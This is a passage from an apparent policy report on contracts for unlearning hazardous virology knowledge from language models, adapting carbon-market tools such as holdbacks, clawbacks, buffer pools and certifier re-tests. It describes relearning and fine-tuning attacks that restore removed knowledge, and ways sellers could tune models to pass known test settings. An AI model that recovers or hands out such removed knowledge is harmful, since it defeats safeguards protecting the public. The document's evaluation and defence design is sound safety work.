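Computing will cost far less than writing good questions and paying people who can devise new attacks. Suppose the tester tries two kinds of fine-tuning on related facts, each with five rotations and six learning rates, plus three unrelated tasks at six learning rates each. At about $50 per run of 10,000 steps on a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing for these 78 runs would cost about $4,000.

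More tests also mean more chances of a false alarm. The certifier should confirm a failure on a reserve set of questions before it affects payment. A missed test would count as a full reversal, as under the carbon rules.

Fast detection is most useful for a closed model, because the developer can withdraw the model and repeat the unlearning. Released copies of an open-weight model cannot be recalled, but detection still lets the buyer correct its public claims and fund other defences. Event triggers will probably serve that purpose better than a full quarterly test.

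### TRIAGE as an early warning

A buyer with many models to check would like something cheaper than a relearning attack. TRIAGE, published in September 2026, might serve. It measures how strongly a model's prediction error on a body of text C depends on each weight, and how much the unlearning changed that pattern:

ΔCoFi(C) = 100% × ‖F(C; θ) − F(C; θ′)‖ ÷ ‖F(C; θ)‖.

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after treatment, and F lists, for each weight examined, the average squared gradient on C. The calculation uses a few hundred samples each of hazardous, neighbouring and general text. If the change is below 1.5% on all three, Ataee and Triantafillou class the treatment as a "no-op", meaning it did essentially nothing.

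They then ran a relearning attack on 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the internal change on hazardous text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy that the attack recovered. Versions with more internal change thus tended to recover more accuracy, which may surprise a buyer. RMU, with a change of about 7%, regained 27 percentage points. The three no-ops regained almost no accuracy because they had lost almost none.

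With only 11 cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Part of the pattern also comes from mixing treatments that did nothing, treatments that suppressed knowledge and treatments that ruined the model. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change is not a certificate of durable removal.

TRIAGE could still help sort unlearned models. If it shows a no-op, the seller should try again before anyone pays for a full test. A large change on general text suggests the model is ruined, while a large change confined to the hazardous subject is a reason to run a relearning attack soon. Monitoring an unchanged file with TRIAGE between tests would reveal nothing new, because the same weights give the same reading. It is useful as an early warning mainly when a new version appears, since a shift from the certified version would be a reason to test sooner.

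### Who pays and who sees the questions

The certifier should receive the same fee whether the model passes or fails. Most simply, the buyer and seller can put the money for all scheduled tests into a separate account when they sign, and the certifier can draw on it. If the seller instead hired a certifier for each test, it could drop one it found too strict. The developer can reasonably pay for tests that its new versions make necessary.

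Hazardous test material should reach as few people as possible. A small vetted group can write the questions, and only the certifier's testers need to hold them, since the buyer needs only the score. A successful attack also creates a working copy of the model with its virology knowledge restored, which is what the buyer paid to avoid. The tests should therefore run on isolated machines, and the certifier should delete every attacked copy afterwards.

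*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model while keeping both the auditor's questions and the developer's weights secret. Each side loads its data in encrypted form into a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and only a single overall score comes out. A signed statement ties that score to a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Customers can later verify that the model they are using is the one that was tested, which guards against a seller testing one file and serving another.

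The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. That is fast enough for test questions but too slow for thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips with the same protection to cut the overhead to about five times. The prototype also compressed the model to four-bit numbers so that it would fit, and compression can itself bring back unlearned knowledge. Both sides must trust the hardware's maker, since a flaw in the seal would expose the questions. For now, sealed hardware suits quick checks of a closed model's version, and relearning tests still need people whom both sides trust.

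### What the seller may know in advance

Sellers should know the subject, the families of attack and the total budget, because those define what they are promising. They also need something to practise on, and a rule against preparing for the test would be impossible to enforce. Preparing for a whole family of attacks is good engineering, and it is how the hardened methods work.

Tang and Khanna's hardened models failed when the retraining was more aggressive than the attacks simulated during treatment. A seller who knew the certifier's settings could build a model that was safe only at those settings. The certifier should therefore be free to choose any settings within the budget and to keep one attack undisclosed. Zhou and colleagues take the same precaution in their internal check, where the provider does not learn the comparison images or the pass boundary before submitting a model.

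The contract should also limit the number of attempts. A model whose true score is 35% has about a 4% chance of passing one attack on the 157-question test. If a seller could submit twenty versions of it, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 56%. Allowing two or three attempts, with every result going to the buyer, would let a seller correct honest mistakes without giving it many chances to pass by luck.

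## Holdbacks, clawbacks and who bears the loss

A failed re-test costs the seller nothing unless the contract sets a financial consequence. Carbon markets cover reversals through shared reserves, insurance, funds and refund clauses. Shared reserves are the best established of these but the least suited to unlearning.

### How carbon markets pay for a reversal

The usual tool is the buffer pool, a shared reserve of credits that replaces reversed ones. Gupton and colleagues cite estimates that these pools hold 10–20% of the credits that projects generate. A project that earns 100,000 credits and contributes 15% puts 15,000 into the pool and can sell the other 85,000. If a fire on another project's land releases 5,000 tons, the issuer cancels 5,000 credits from the pool, and the buyers' claims remain true.

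The pool doesn't itself reduce the risk of fire, and it can give owners a reason to prevent fires only if careful owners contribute less. Some issuers apply one formula to every project in a region, so an owner who thins the trees contributes as much as a neighbour who doesn't. Others assess each project separately, which can reward good management, but they rely on information from the owner, who may understate the risk.

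Even a long-running buffer pool can be far too small. In *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (*Nature*, 2026), Wu, Badgley and colleagues combined forest inventories, satellite data and machine learning to map the risk of carbon loss across the contiguous United States over 100 years. They found that the pool for California's forest programme, the largest there, is probably too small by an average factor of 6.3. The factor could be anywhere from 2.2 to 8.0, given uncertainty about the climate, fire severity and other carbon stores.

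Many crediting rules assume that risk is the same at all times and places, according to the University of Utah's *Carbon markets underestimate risks U.S. forests face from climate change*. When the researchers added climate change to their model, the share of the country likely to lose carbon to wildfire rose from 10% to 33%, while the shares for drought and insects rose by only two points each. If the average factor of 6.3 applied, a project that now sets aside 10% of its credits would have to set aside 63%, and one that sets aside 20% would need more credits than it earned.

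Cullenward, a co-author of the study, complains in the Kleinman Center's *An Empirical Approach to Quantifying Forest Carbon Risks* that crediting programmes publish their risk figures without traceable data or methods. Cullenward also sits on the UN's expert panel, whose draft risk tool extends the same research to the rest of the world. Anyone sizing a reserve for unlearning would have much less data, because there is no comparable record of how often treated models fail.

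Insurance transfers the risk to an insurer in return for a premium. Gupton and colleagues report that private policies typically last one to five years, so a forest with a 40-year guarantee needs many renewals, and the insurer can refuse to renew if the risk has risen. Policies for project developers generally cover only unavoidable reversals, because a developer with full cover would have less reason to look after the trees. Buyers may get broader cover because they do not manage the forest. If the insurer pays in cash, the policyholder must spend it on new credits to keep the original promise.

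A carbon trust fund collects a fee on each credit and gives it to an independent trustee, who invests the money and pays for replacements. The fund can outlast the companies that paid into it, but it can run out of money if the fees or investment returns are too low. Such funds are still limited to pilots and feasibility studies.

This report earlier used "contracted durability" as another name for the guaranteed period, but the term now has a stricter meaning. RMI, an energy research organisation that helped write a white paper on the idea, defines it by two functions. Somebody must have an enforceable duty to make good any reversal, and the money or credits to do so must be available for the whole required period. According to the American Forest Foundation's *New Approach Could Help Solve One of Carbon Markets' Biggest Problems* (2026), a trust or a series of replacement purchases can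 perform both functions, but a buffer pool or an insurance policy alone does not. The foundation has an interest in this conclusion because it worked on the white paper and plans to pilot a trust.

Beyond Alliance, a coalition of companies that also worked on the paper, raised a practical problem with replacement purchases in its comments on the draft UN standard. Most of the companies it consulted thought such purchases were unworkable because a buyer could face future bills that nobody had set money aside for. These companies wanted to settle the risk with a single payment when they bought the credit.

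### A shared reserve when failures come together

Pooling depends on failures being mostly independent. Suppose a group of buyers signs 20 unlearning contracts, each with a 10% chance of reversal, and keeps a reserve large enough to cover four reversals. These inputs, like those in every calculation below, are hypothetical.

On average, two contracts fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more is

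1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.043, summing over k = 0 to 4.

The reserve therefore falls short about 4% of the time, and usually by only one contract. Now suppose all 20 sellers use the same method, and there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a way to break it. The average number of failures is still two, but the reserve now falls short 10% of the time, and when it does, it covers only a fifth of the loss. Covering the whole loss would take a reserve for all 20 contracts, so pooling would save nothing.

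The pool could spread its contracts across different methods. For example, it might hold five contracts on each of four methods, where each method has a 10% chance of breaking. A reserve that covers five contracts would then fall short only if at least two methods broke, which happens about 5% of the time. A reserve that covers four would fall short 34% of the time, because any single break would exceed it. The reserve should therefore be large enough to cover every contract that uses the most popular method.

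This works only if methods fail separately, and the evidence on that is mixed. Training on twenty examples restored substantial knowledge after each of the fourteen methods tested on the invented authors, which suggests that different methods share a weakness. But training on unrelated tasks undid NPO much more than RMU. Forest fires also cluster in hot, dry years, but unlearning carries the further risk that someone who learns how to reverse it in one model may be able to reverse it in others.

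For an open-weight model, even a full reserve could hold only money, which can't reverse the loss because a released model can't be recalled. In carbon storage, a reserve can replace a lost ton of carbon dioxide with another stored ton.

Insurance fits the timescale better, since a single policy could cover a three-year guarantee. However, an insurer would have no record of past losses to help it set a price, and one new technique could produce claims on every policy at once. The insurer would probably limit how much cover it sold on any one unlearning method. A trust's main advantage is investment growth, which is small over three years. At a 5% annual return, a dollar grows to about seven dollars in 40 years, but to only $1.16 in three.

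### What Frontier's contract covers

Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) requires storage for at least 1,000 years. The buyer pays on delivery. If the supplier breaks the agreement or its measurement rules, and this leads or contributes to a reversal (a release of stored carbon dioxide), the supplier must offer replacement credits that the buyer accepts or, failing that, refund what the buyer paid for the affected credits.

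The clause does not expressly cover a supplier who follows every rule but still loses the carbon. A buyer might still argue that a ton that escaped after ten years never met the 1,000-year definition, but the clause would apply only if that argument succeeded. Once the project is operating, a general cap limits the supplier's liability to the contract's total value, with exceptions that include fraud and gross negligence.

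Bebbington explains that Frontier chose these limits because some early technologies are bound to fail, and it did not want enormous penalties to keep entrepreneurs and investors away. If a project clearly will not work, Frontier prefers to end the contract without damages and spend the money elsewhere.

Other carbon contracts go further. Jena and Greenfogel (2025), in *Standardized CROAs*, reviewed six templates, including Frontier's, for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. One requires the seller to maintain a "recourse pool" of credits throughout the durability period as security against reversals. The review also describes terms under which a contractor monitors the project and the buyer's remedy depends on whether the reversal was avoidable.

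If refunds for failed unlearning depended on the seller's fault, the buyer would bear the most likely loss, because a researcher can break a method six months after the seller applied it carefully and reported every test honestly. Frontier does not apply new measurement standards to credits already delivered. An unlearning contract would need a different rule because, while a better way of measuring stored carbon does not release any of it, a newly published attack can expose the knowledge in a model the buyer has already paid for.

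### A $10 million contract

A holdback is the part of the price that the buyer, or a neutral party, keeps until the model passes later tests. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million. The seller gets $4 million when the model passes its acceptance test and $2 million after each of three yearly re-tests, but nothing more once a reversal occurs. If the model has a 30% chance of reversal each year, the outcomes are:

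| Outcome | Probability | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first re-test | 30% | $4 million |
| Passes one, then fails | 21% | $6 million |
| Passes two, then fails | 14.7% | $8 million |
| Passes all three | 34.3% | $10 million |

With s as the chance of surviving each year, the expected payment in millions of dollars is

4 + 2(s + s² + s³) = 4 + 2(0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343) = 7.07.

The seller can raise its price, so the buyer doesn't necessarily save $2.93 million. A seller that needs $10 million on average would ask for about $14.2 million on the same payment schedule. The holdback does, however, let a seller with a more durable method quote a lower price.

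A clawback is a duty to repay money already received. Suppose the buyer pays the full $10 million at the start, and the seller must return $2 million for each re-test the model fails, so a failure in the first year costs the seller $6 million. If the seller is certain to repay, the buyer's expected cost is again $7.07 million, ignoring interest. If the buyer collects only half of what it is owed, its expected cost rises to $8.53 million.

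Collecting half is a guess, but lending records suggest it is plausible. Kenyon, Berrahoui and Macrina (2022), in *Transparency principle for carbon emissions drives sustainable finance*, report that lenders have historically recovered about 75% of project-finance loans after a default, but only about 40% of corporate loans. At those rates, the expected cost would be $7.80 million or $8.83 million, respectively. A young unlearning company may own little besides computers and code, so its customers could recover less than ordinary lenders do. Some sellers would stay solvent and repay in full.

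The payment terms also affect which method a seller chooses to offer. Suppose a durable method costs $5 million to develop and apply, with a 5% yearly risk of reversal, and a weak one costs $1 million, with a 60% yearly risk. Both pass the acceptance test. The seller's expected profits are:

| Payment terms | Durable method | Weak method |
|---|---|---|
| Full prepayment, no clawback | $5.00 million | $9.00 million |
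| Full prepayment, half the clawback collected | $4.71 million | $6.62 million |
| Holdback | $4.42 million | $4.25 million |

The seller earns more from the weak method under plain prepayment, and also under a clawback that the buyer can only half enforce. Under the holdback, the durable method is slightly more profitable, but the weak method would earn more if the holdback were smaller than about $5.75 million. A clawback would make the durable method more profitable only if the buyer could collect about 96% of what it was owed.

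Those thresholds depend on the invented costs and risks, so a buyer would need to recalculate them from actual bids. A strict acceptance test would also help, because the weak method would often fail it before the seller earned anything. If an untreated rival model is likely to appear within a year, three tests four months apart would suit the buyer better than three yearly ones.

A holdback gives the buyer a conflict of interest too, because a buyer who keeps the money after a failed test saves $2 million or more. The parties should therefore keep the money in a neutral account and release it only on the certifier's result. They could also agree to send forfeited instalments to another defence, such as screening DNA orders, so that the buyer does not profit from a disputed result.

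### Who is at fault

The seller should lose its unpaid instalments after any reversal within the agreed attack budget, whether or not it did anything wrong. It should return money already received only if it behaved badly, for example by hiding a known weakness or misreporting a test. In the example, if the method fails in the first year, an honest seller keeps the $4 million it has already received, but a dishonest one has to return it.

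Sellers will object most to bearing losses from techniques that nobody had thought of when they signed, because they cannot stop other people from doing research and this rule makes them partly insurers. But the seller chose the method, knows it better than the buyer does, and can price the risk. The UN carbon rules' default on unforeseen causes also supports putting these losses on the seller. The agreed budget and the size of the holdback limit how much the seller can lose.

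A seller might instead claim force majeure, meaning an event outside its control that excuses it from performing. Frontier's template limits this to events the party could not reasonably have anticipated. So many defences have failed under outside testing that an unlearning seller should expect some attack to succeed, though it may not know which. To avoid a dispute, the contract should state that a new attack within the budget is not force majeure.

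| What happened | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| An attack within the budget worked, known or not at signing | Seller, up to the holdback |
| Unrelated fine-tuning or a listed compression format restored the knowledge | Seller, up to the holdback |
| The seller hid a weakness or misreported a test | Seller, including money already received |
| The developer trained the model on related material, leaked the original weights or refused a test | Developer |
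| A customer of a closed model trained it on forbidden text | Customer, with the developer liable to the buyer |
| The attack cost more than the agreed budget | Buyer |

The only outsiders in the table are customers of a closed model, who have agreed to terms of use and whom the developer can identify. A stranger who downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model has usually made no promise to the buyer, may be impossible to find and probably could not pay, so assigning the loss to that person would in practice leave it with the buyer.

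The developer needs its own contract with the buyer, because some of its mistakes can harm the buyer without reversing the unlearning. For example, if the developer lets someone steal the original, untreated weights, the buyer loses the protection it paid for, even though the treated model still passes every test. The developer must also not be able to deprive the seller of its instalments by refusing a re-test. If it refuses, the seller should be paid as if the model had passed, and the developer should compensate the buyer.

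When the developer has changed the model, the certifier can divide the loss between the seller and the developer by testing both the certified file and the current version. Suppose the contract allows an excess of 5 percentage points over a never-learned model, and the same relearning test finds an excess of 8 points in the certified file and 20 in the current version. The certified file is 3 points over the limit and the current version is 15 over, so the seller bears a fifth of the loss and the developer bears the rest. This resembles the UN rule that divides lost tons between avoidable and unavoidable causes. The division is rough, because the original weakness may have made the developer's change more damaging, but the parties can calculate it without arguing about anyone's intentions.

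### The right to repair

Carbon contracts often let a seller fix a failure before the buyer ends the agreement. Orrick's *Make Good Strategies for Long-Term Carbon Removal Offtakes* (2026) describes how a seller can make up missing credits by supplying more from the same project, supplying similar ones from another project, paying a fixed sum per credit, or taking longer to deliver. Orrick, a law firm that helped draft Frontier's template, advises buyers to cap any extension and consider asking for extra credits in return. It also warns that a seller who can pay a capped sum for each missing credit may never deliver any.

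If a closed model fails a test, its developer can withdraw it and return it to service once a re-treated version passes the full acceptance test. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies already in circulation, so the buyer has no reason to grant a repair period, and payment should stop when the certifier confirms the reversal.

Allowing repair without penalty can undo the incentive that the holdback created. Suppose each repair costs the seller $500,000 and succeeds 80% of the time, and a repaired model earns that year's full $2 million. The weak method then has an expected profit of $6.88 million, against $4.81 million for the durable one, because the seller can keep patching it cheaply. If the seller must still attempt the repair but loses that year's instalment, the durable method again has the higher expected profit, at $4.57 million against $4.33 million.

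Losing the instalment is also fair to the seller, because the buyer did not get a full year of protection. Somebody may have used the restored knowledge before the test detected it, and withdrawing the model does not take back the answers it gave. The seller should have a deadline for repairs, perhaps 60 days, and the model should stay out of service until the certifier has passed it. Otherwise, a seller could keep a failed model in use by promising to fix it.

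### When the seller cannot pay

Under Frontier's template, the buyer can end the contract if the supplier becomes insolvent. This protects money the buyer has not yet paid, but does little to recover money the supplier has already spent. A holdback in a neutral account also protects the buyer's money, because the buyer never has to ask an insolvent company for a refund. If the seller goes bankrupt but the model keeps passing its tests, the instalments should go to the seller's creditors, since the buyer is still getting what it paid for.

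A clawback is most likely to fail when buyers need it. If a seller has 20 prepaid contracts like the one in the example, and one attack defeats the unlearning in all of them in the first year, the seller owes $120 million at once. The same attack has also destroyed the value of the seller's main product, so its financial health before the attack would be a poor guide to whether it can pay.

Buyers can ask a third party to guarantee the seller's promise. Frontier's template includes an optional guarantee under which a supplier's parent company takes on the supplier's obligations. A bank can issue a letter of credit, and Beyond Alliance suggests surety bonds, in which a third party promises to pay if the seller does not. All of these cost money, and a bank or bond company would worry about the same shared failure that an insurer would.

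A carbon registry can use its shared reserve as a last resort. In *Evolving permanence approach to mitigate carbon offset reversal risk*, the energy lawyer Pamela Wu (2026) describes new rules at the Climate Action Reserve, a US registry. Projects must monitor their carbon and compensate for any losses for a standard 40 years. The registry's buffer pool covers unavoidable reversals, and avoidable ones if the project does not compensate the buyer. An unlearning reserve could likewise pay when a single seller fails for ordinary business reasons, such as losing its investors. It would face the difficulty described earlier if a new technique bankrupted several sellers at once.

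A developer that buys unlearning for a closed model needs more than money, because the model may need a repair after the seller has gone out of business. The seller could deposit its code and instructions with a neutral party, who would release them to the developer if the seller became insolvent. Without this deposit, the developer would have to find another method and pay for a new acceptance test while the model stayed out of service.

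### Whether strict terms shut out small research groups

The holdback makes durability more profitable on average but much harder to finance, which is hard on the universities and small teams that do much of the research on durable unlearning. In the example, the durable method costs $5 million, and the seller must raise all of it before receiving any payment. The first payment covers only $4 million, so if the method then fails its first re-test, the seller loses $1 million without having done anything wrong. The seller of the weak method needs only $1 million to start and is in profit as soon as the model passes its acceptance test.

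Borrowing against later payments may not solve this. Orrick notes that lenders examine a carbon project's contract closely, and that uncapped liability makes the project harder to finance. A lender to an unlearning group would also see that $6 million of the price depends on nobody finding a better attack. Large companies can cover that risk with their own funds, so strict terms could leave the market to them even if their methods aren't the best.

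Frontier's experience seems to support leniency. Latitude Media called Frontier's generous treatment of startups on shortfalls, delays and damages perhaps the most notable difference between its template and contracts in other industries. Bebbington writes that Frontier does not ask for collateral because its suppliers are often small startups that would need a lot of time and extra funding to provide it.

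That reasoning also applies to a group that never produces a working method, because the buyer has not paid and can spend the money elsewhere. It applies less well to a reversal after delivery. Bebbington justifies the absence of fixed damages partly by arguing that a buyer loses very little when carbon removal arrives late or falls short. A buyer who allowed public use of a model because it was certified as safe may lose much more.

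Buyers can help small groups without weakening the guarantee, for example by paying for research separately. Frontier's 2024 request for proposals directed early projects towards small advance purchases and more mature ones towards delivery contracts. Lithos, a company that spreads crushed rock on farmland to absorb carbon dioxide, was paid in advance in 2022. It later won a $57.1 million contract to remove 154,240 tons, Latitude Media reported. An unlearning buyer could similarly fund a university group to develop a method and publish the results of outside attacks, with no repayment if the method fails. The group would sign a contract with a holdback only after the method had survived those attacks.

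The buyer can also raise the first payment without reducing the holdback. Paying $5 million on certification and withholding $6 million pending the re-tests would cover the durable method's costs and leave its advantage over the weak one unchanged. The total price would rise to $11 million, so the buyer would pay more in return for a wider choice of sellers.

A larger company could carry the risk instead. The research group would license its method for a fixed fee, and the company would apply it, sign the guarantee and wait for the later payments. The group would give up some profit in return for certainty. This is probably the most realistic route for a university, which is unlikely to want a three-year financial liability for what strangers might do to a model. But it depends on a company being willing to back a method it did not invent, and an honest seller may struggle to find one until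 some methods have a record of surviving re-tests.
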